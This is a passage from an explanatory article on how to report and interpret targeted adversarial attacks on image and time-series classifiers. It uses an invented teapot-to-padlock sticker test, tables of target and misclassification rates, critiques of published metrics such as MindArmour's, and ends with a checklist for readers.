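| Coffeepot | 45 | 130 | 70 |
| Pitcher | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Combination lock | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| All remaining classes | 5 | 48 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 220 | 200 |

The two stickers have similar totals but different mixes of wrong classes. "Coffeepot" is the classifier's usual mistake for a teapot, with or without dots, but "combination lock" is common only with the attack sticker. That sticker apparently pushes the classifier towards locks even when it doesn't answer "padlock". The 60 "combination lock" frames still count as "other". Adding them to the target count afterwards would raise the target rate to 62%.

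For each clip, the report gives the number of frames on target, here sorted from highest to lowest:

50, 49, 48, 47, 46, 45, 42, 40, 38, 34, 30, 26, 21, 16, 12, 8, 5, 2, 1, 0.

The sticker worked in nearly every frame for some teapots and almost never for others, so 56% is not a typical result for a single teapot. If the report also identifies each teapot, readers can check whether the failures have something in common, such as a dark glaze. With random dots, the model gave the target class in no more than three frames of any clip. The excess target rate is 54 points, with an interval of roughly 37 to 71 points.

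Finally, the report states what the tester fixed before filming:

- The accepted label was "teapot" only.
- The target was "padlock", drawn at random from the other 999 classes.
- The frames were every tenth one, starting when the whole teapot came into view and stopping at 50.
- The prediction was the class with the highest score, with no confidence threshold.
- The tester computed and printed one attack sticker, and made 20 random-dot stickers, one for each teapot.

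A dated public copy of the list lets readers check that the tester kept to it. The report should include any changes, such as a clip that had to be filmed again because a battery ran out.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

A claim about a targeted attack should be no stronger than the counts support. The table lists some common claims, from weak to strong, with the evidence each needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | In the invented report |
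|---|---|---|
| The classifier errs more often with the sticker on | Error rates with and without it | 76% against 6% |
| The sticker causes errors | The same, with scene, path and light matched | Yes, if the clips match |
| The arrangement of the dots causes errors | A control with random dots | 76% against 24% |
| The sticker often produces "padlock" | The target rate, for a target fixed in advance | 56% |
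| The sticker produces "padlock" more often than random dots do | The excess target rate | 54 points |
| The method can produce a class of the attacker's choice | Several targets tried on the same objects | No evidence |
| The sticker controls the output | A target rate near 100% in nearly every clip | No |

The 54-point excess is good evidence that this sticker pushes the classifier towards "padlock", but not that the same method would work for "envelope" or "violin". "Steers the classifier towards 'padlock'" is about as strong as the wording should get. "Controls the output" would be wrong even for "padlock", since 44% of frames got some other label and more than half of those labels were correct.

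Small differences in wording also change how much evidence a sentence needs. One successful frame is enough to support "can". "Consistently" and "reliably" describe the variation between clips, so an average can't support them. "Fools the classifier" may refer to the target rate or the misclassification rate, so it is better to name the rate. A test on one classifier supports a claim about that classifier, but not about "vision systems", which would require tests on many more.

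### Combining several pairs

A tester needs several pairs of true class and target class to make a claim about a method. In this invented example, a tester uses one method for six pairs. The figures are percentages of each pair's frames.

| True class → target | Correct | Target | Other | Target with random dots | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana → hammer | 4 | 92 | 4 | 1 | 91 |
| Banana → padlock | 11 | 83 | 6 | 0 | 83 |
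| Teapot → envelope | 9 | 79 | 12 | 30 | 49 |
| Teapot → padlock | 24 | 56 | 20 | 2 | 54 |
| Umbrella → violin | 8 | 10 | 82 | 1 | 9 |
| Backpack → toaster | 70 | 4 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 21 | 54 | 25 | 6 | 48 |

The method worked very well on bananas but almost never reached the target on umbrellas or backpacks. The mean row looks much like the result for teapot and padlock, as though the method always worked moderately well. The classifier still recognised most of the backpacks, but it labelled 82% of the umbrella frames as neither an umbrella nor a violin. A tester who left out the umbrella and backpack pairs as "unsuccessful attacks" would report a mean target rate of 77.5%.

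The tester can print every row for six pairs, but with hundreds can put the rows in a data file and print the mean, the standard deviation (here 38 points), and the lowest and highest rates. Readers can use the lowest rate, 4%, to test a claim that the method can reach any target. The highest, 92%, is the defender's worst case. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) lists average-case evaluation among the flaws of DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences.

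An average can also be far from every individual result. In Filus and Cruz-Duarte's tests with the distant targets chosen by BERT, the mean targeted success rate was 41%. Six of the 15 combinations of attack and classifier had rates of 86% or more, and the other nine had 13% or less. Filus and Cruz-Duarte print all 15 results as well as the standard deviation, minimum and maximum, so readers can see the gap.

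Pooling the frames from all pairs is riskier than averaging the pairs' rates because it gives more weight to pairs with more frames. If the tester had filmed 5,000 frames for each banana pair and 500 for each of the others, the pooled target rate would be 79% instead of 54%.

The report should also give the number of perturbations tried for each pair, including discarded ones. If a weak method produces a working sticker one time in ten, a tester who prints 20 stickers has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one that works. If one does, the report should say "one of 20 stickers worked" rather than "our sticker worked". Choosing the best of several stickers is legitimate if an attacker could do the same, but the tester should choose it on one set of clips and measure its target rate on another. Otherwise the rate will partly reflect luck in the clips used to choose the sticker.

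### What incomplete figures leave open

Many published reports leave out at least one of the three counts. A reader can sometimes calculate a missing count, and can otherwise work out the range it must fall in. All figures in this table are percentages of the same inputs.

| Published | Correct | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rate 60% | 0 to 40 | 60 | 0 to 40 |
| Misclassification rate 93% | 7 | 0 to 93 | 0 to 93 |
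| Accuracy under attack 24% | 24 | 0 to 76 | 0 to 76 |
| Target rate 60%, misclassification rate 93% | 7 | 60 | 33 |

Actual results can vary as widely as these ranges allow. Chen and colleagues' person and sports-ball signs both had an untargeted success rate of 93%, but their target rates were 87% and 40%. The case in the third row is common because accuracy is the standard measure for classifiers. HEART's documentation, for example, recommends it as the main way to evaluate attacks on them.

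If the two rates in the last row have different denominators, the reader can't subtract them to get the rate for other wrong classes, but can still narrow its range. Suppose a paper reports 90% clean accuracy, a target rate of 60% over all inputs and a misclassification rate of 80% over the clean-correct ones. Errors on clean-correct inputs are then 0.9 × 80% = 72% of all inputs. The model may be right or wrong under attack on the other 10%, which it got wrong when clean. The misclassification rate over all inputs is therefore between 72% and 82%, and the rate for other wrong classes is between 12% and 22%.

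A fooling rate that counts changed labels needs more care, because an unchanged label isn't necessarily correct. Let F be the share of labels that changed, t the target rate and a the clean accuracy. At most F of the inputs can have gone from correct to wrong, so the correct rate c under attack is at least a − F. For the upper limit, a correct prediction under attack is either unchanged or was wrong before. This gives

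a − F ≤ c ≤ (1 − F) + (1 − a),

and c also can't be below 0 or above 1 − t.

The table applies these limits to two MobileNetV2 results from Filus and Cruz-Duarte, where the target was the wrong class that CLIP rated closest in meaning. They don't give the classifier's clean accuracy on their images, so the last column uses 75% as an illustration.

| Attack | Changed | Target | Unchanged | Correct, if clean accuracy is 75% |
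|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 47% | 47% | 53% | 28% to 53% |
| SPSA | 98% | 36% | 2% | 0% to 27% |

A reader who takes "unchanged" to mean "correct" would get a correct rate of 53% for C&W, the highest possible value. For SPSA they would get 2%, although up to 27% of the predictions could be correct. Reporting the clean accuracy would have narrowed both ranges of possible correct rates, and reporting the correct rate under attack would have made the ranges unnecessary.

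In 14 of the 60 results that Filus and Cruz-Duarte report for targets close in meaning, the target rate is higher than the fooling rate, so the model must have already classified some images as the target before the attack. This doesn't happen in any of the 60 results for distant targets, probably because a classifier is more likely to confuse related classes on clean images.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte also report a dissimilarity score, which measures how far the predicted class is from the true one according to the classifier's weights. The score is zero if every prediction is correct. But it is an average, so a few distant errors can give the same score as many close ones. Readers therefore can't work out the correct rate from it.

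### A misclassification rate that counts only target hits

A published rate sometimes isn't defined the way its name suggests. MindArmour is a library for testing models under attack, made for Huawei's machine-learning framework MindSpore. In its *Source code for mindarmour.evaluations.attack_evaluation*, the function `mis_classification_rate()` divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of inputs. An attack succeeds if the prediction differs from the true label when the user sets `targeted=False`, or if it equals the target when `targeted=True`.

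For the attack sticker in the invented report, the function would therefore return 0.76 in untargeted mode and 0.56 in targeted mode, and label both the misclassification rate. Someone who read 0.56 as the misclassification rate would conclude that the classifier got 44% of the frames right, when it actually got 24% right.

The source code quoted above is from version 0.7 of the MindSpore library, and version 1.3 selects successes the same way. The current documentation, MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.evaluations*, still describes the function's output as the misclassification rate and doesn't mention that its meaning depends on the mode. The documentation doesn't include the calculation, so it doesn't show whether the newest code still behaves this way.

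A user can check whether a function still counts target hits in targeted mode by running it on the three predictions in the documentation's example. Numbering the classes from 0, the true labels are 3, 1 and 0, and the predictions under attack are 3, 2 and 1. Two of the three predictions are wrong, so the misclassification rate is 67%. If the user sets class 2 as the target for all three inputs, only one prediction matches the target. A function that returns 33% in targeted mode is therefore still counting target hits.

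The function also gives the full breakdown when run in both modes on the same predictions. If the untargeted result is m and the targeted result is t, the other rate is m − t and the correct rate is 1 − m, because both results have the same denominator. The user has to make sure that no target equals the true label, since the version 0.7 code doesn't check this and would count a correct answer as a successful attack.

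Using one name for two quantities does less harm when the documentation explains what the name means in each case. *Evaluation*, a page from another toolkit's documentation, also uses the single name "attack success rate", but it states that a targeted attack succeeds when the model gives the target class and an untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong class.

### A target hit that must also change the prediction

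*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its attacks on models that classify recordings such as heartbeats try to change the predicted class while keeping the model's explanation plausible. A trial succeeds if the prediction is the target class and differs from the prediction for the clean recording.

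The second condition excludes recordings that the model assigned to the target class before the attack. It makes no difference in this study, because the researchers attack only correctly classified recordings and choose a target other than the true class. It would matter if they also attacked misclassified recordings.

These definitions give quite different numbers for the earlier example of 100 images, where the model under attack classified 32 correctly, 45 as the target class and 23 as another wrong class.

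| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fooling rate of Filus and Cruz-Duarte | 59% |
| Targeted success rate of Filus and Cruz-Duarte | 45% |
| MindArmour's misclassification rate, untargeted | 68% |
| MindArmour's misclassification rate, targeted | 45% |
| Attack success rate of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 50% |

The last figure is higher than 45% despite the stricter rule, because its denominator is the clean-correct images.

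Wang, Liu and colleagues also test random perturbations, so readers can calculate an excess target rate. On the heartbeat data, with one of the three explanation methods, their attack reached the target in 95.1% of trials and a random perturbation in 9.3%, an excess of about 86 percentage points. On LowVar, an artificial dataset with four classes, the rates were 84.8% and 1.4%. These are strong results for targeting, but the paper doesn't separate the misses into correct answers and other wrong classes. On LowVar, the model may have classified anywhere from 0% to 15.2% of the attacked examples correctly.

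A reader can work out all three rates for one dataset. The epilepsy test uses only seizure recordings, and the only other class, "non-seizure", is the target. The attack succeeded in 19.4% of trials, so the breakdown must be 80.6% correct, 19.4% target and 0% other.

The same dataset helps to identify a problem with the paper's second measure, an F1 score. F1 combines two things: how many predictions of a class are right, and how many members of the class the model finds. Wang, Liu and colleagues treat the target as the right answer and describe the score as micro-averaged, which means adding up the hits and misses over all classes before calculating it. With H hits and M misses, each miss counts once as a wrong prediction of one class and once as a failure to find another, so

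F1 = 2H / (2H + M + M) = H / (H + M),

which is the same as the attack success rate. The published scores are different. On the epilepsy data, a standard attack called PGD has a success rate of 19.1% and an F1 score of 16.0%.

Those two numbers agree if the score is instead an unweighted average over the classes. The F1 score for "non-seizure" would be 2 × 0.191 / 1.191 = 32%, and the score for "seizure", which is never the target, would be zero, so the average would be 16%. The published score is therefore probably this average, which on this dataset gives half its weight to a class that the attack never tried to produce, so the success rate is the safer number to use.

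### A checklist for readers

The first omissions on this list weaken a claim of targeting the most. (For a claim that the model no longer recognises the object, the fourth question would come first.)

1. Did the tester choose the target before seeing the attacked predictions?
2. Does the report give the target rate itself, and not only a misclassification rate or an undefined "success rate"?
3. How often did a control perturbation, or one built for another target, produce the same class?
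4. Does the report give the correct rate or the other rate, with the same denominator as the target rate?
5. How many pairs and perturbations did the tester try, and does the report include the failures?
6. How many separate images, objects or clips are behind the percentage?
7. What did the model predict for the clean inputs?
8. Which classes make up the "other" count?
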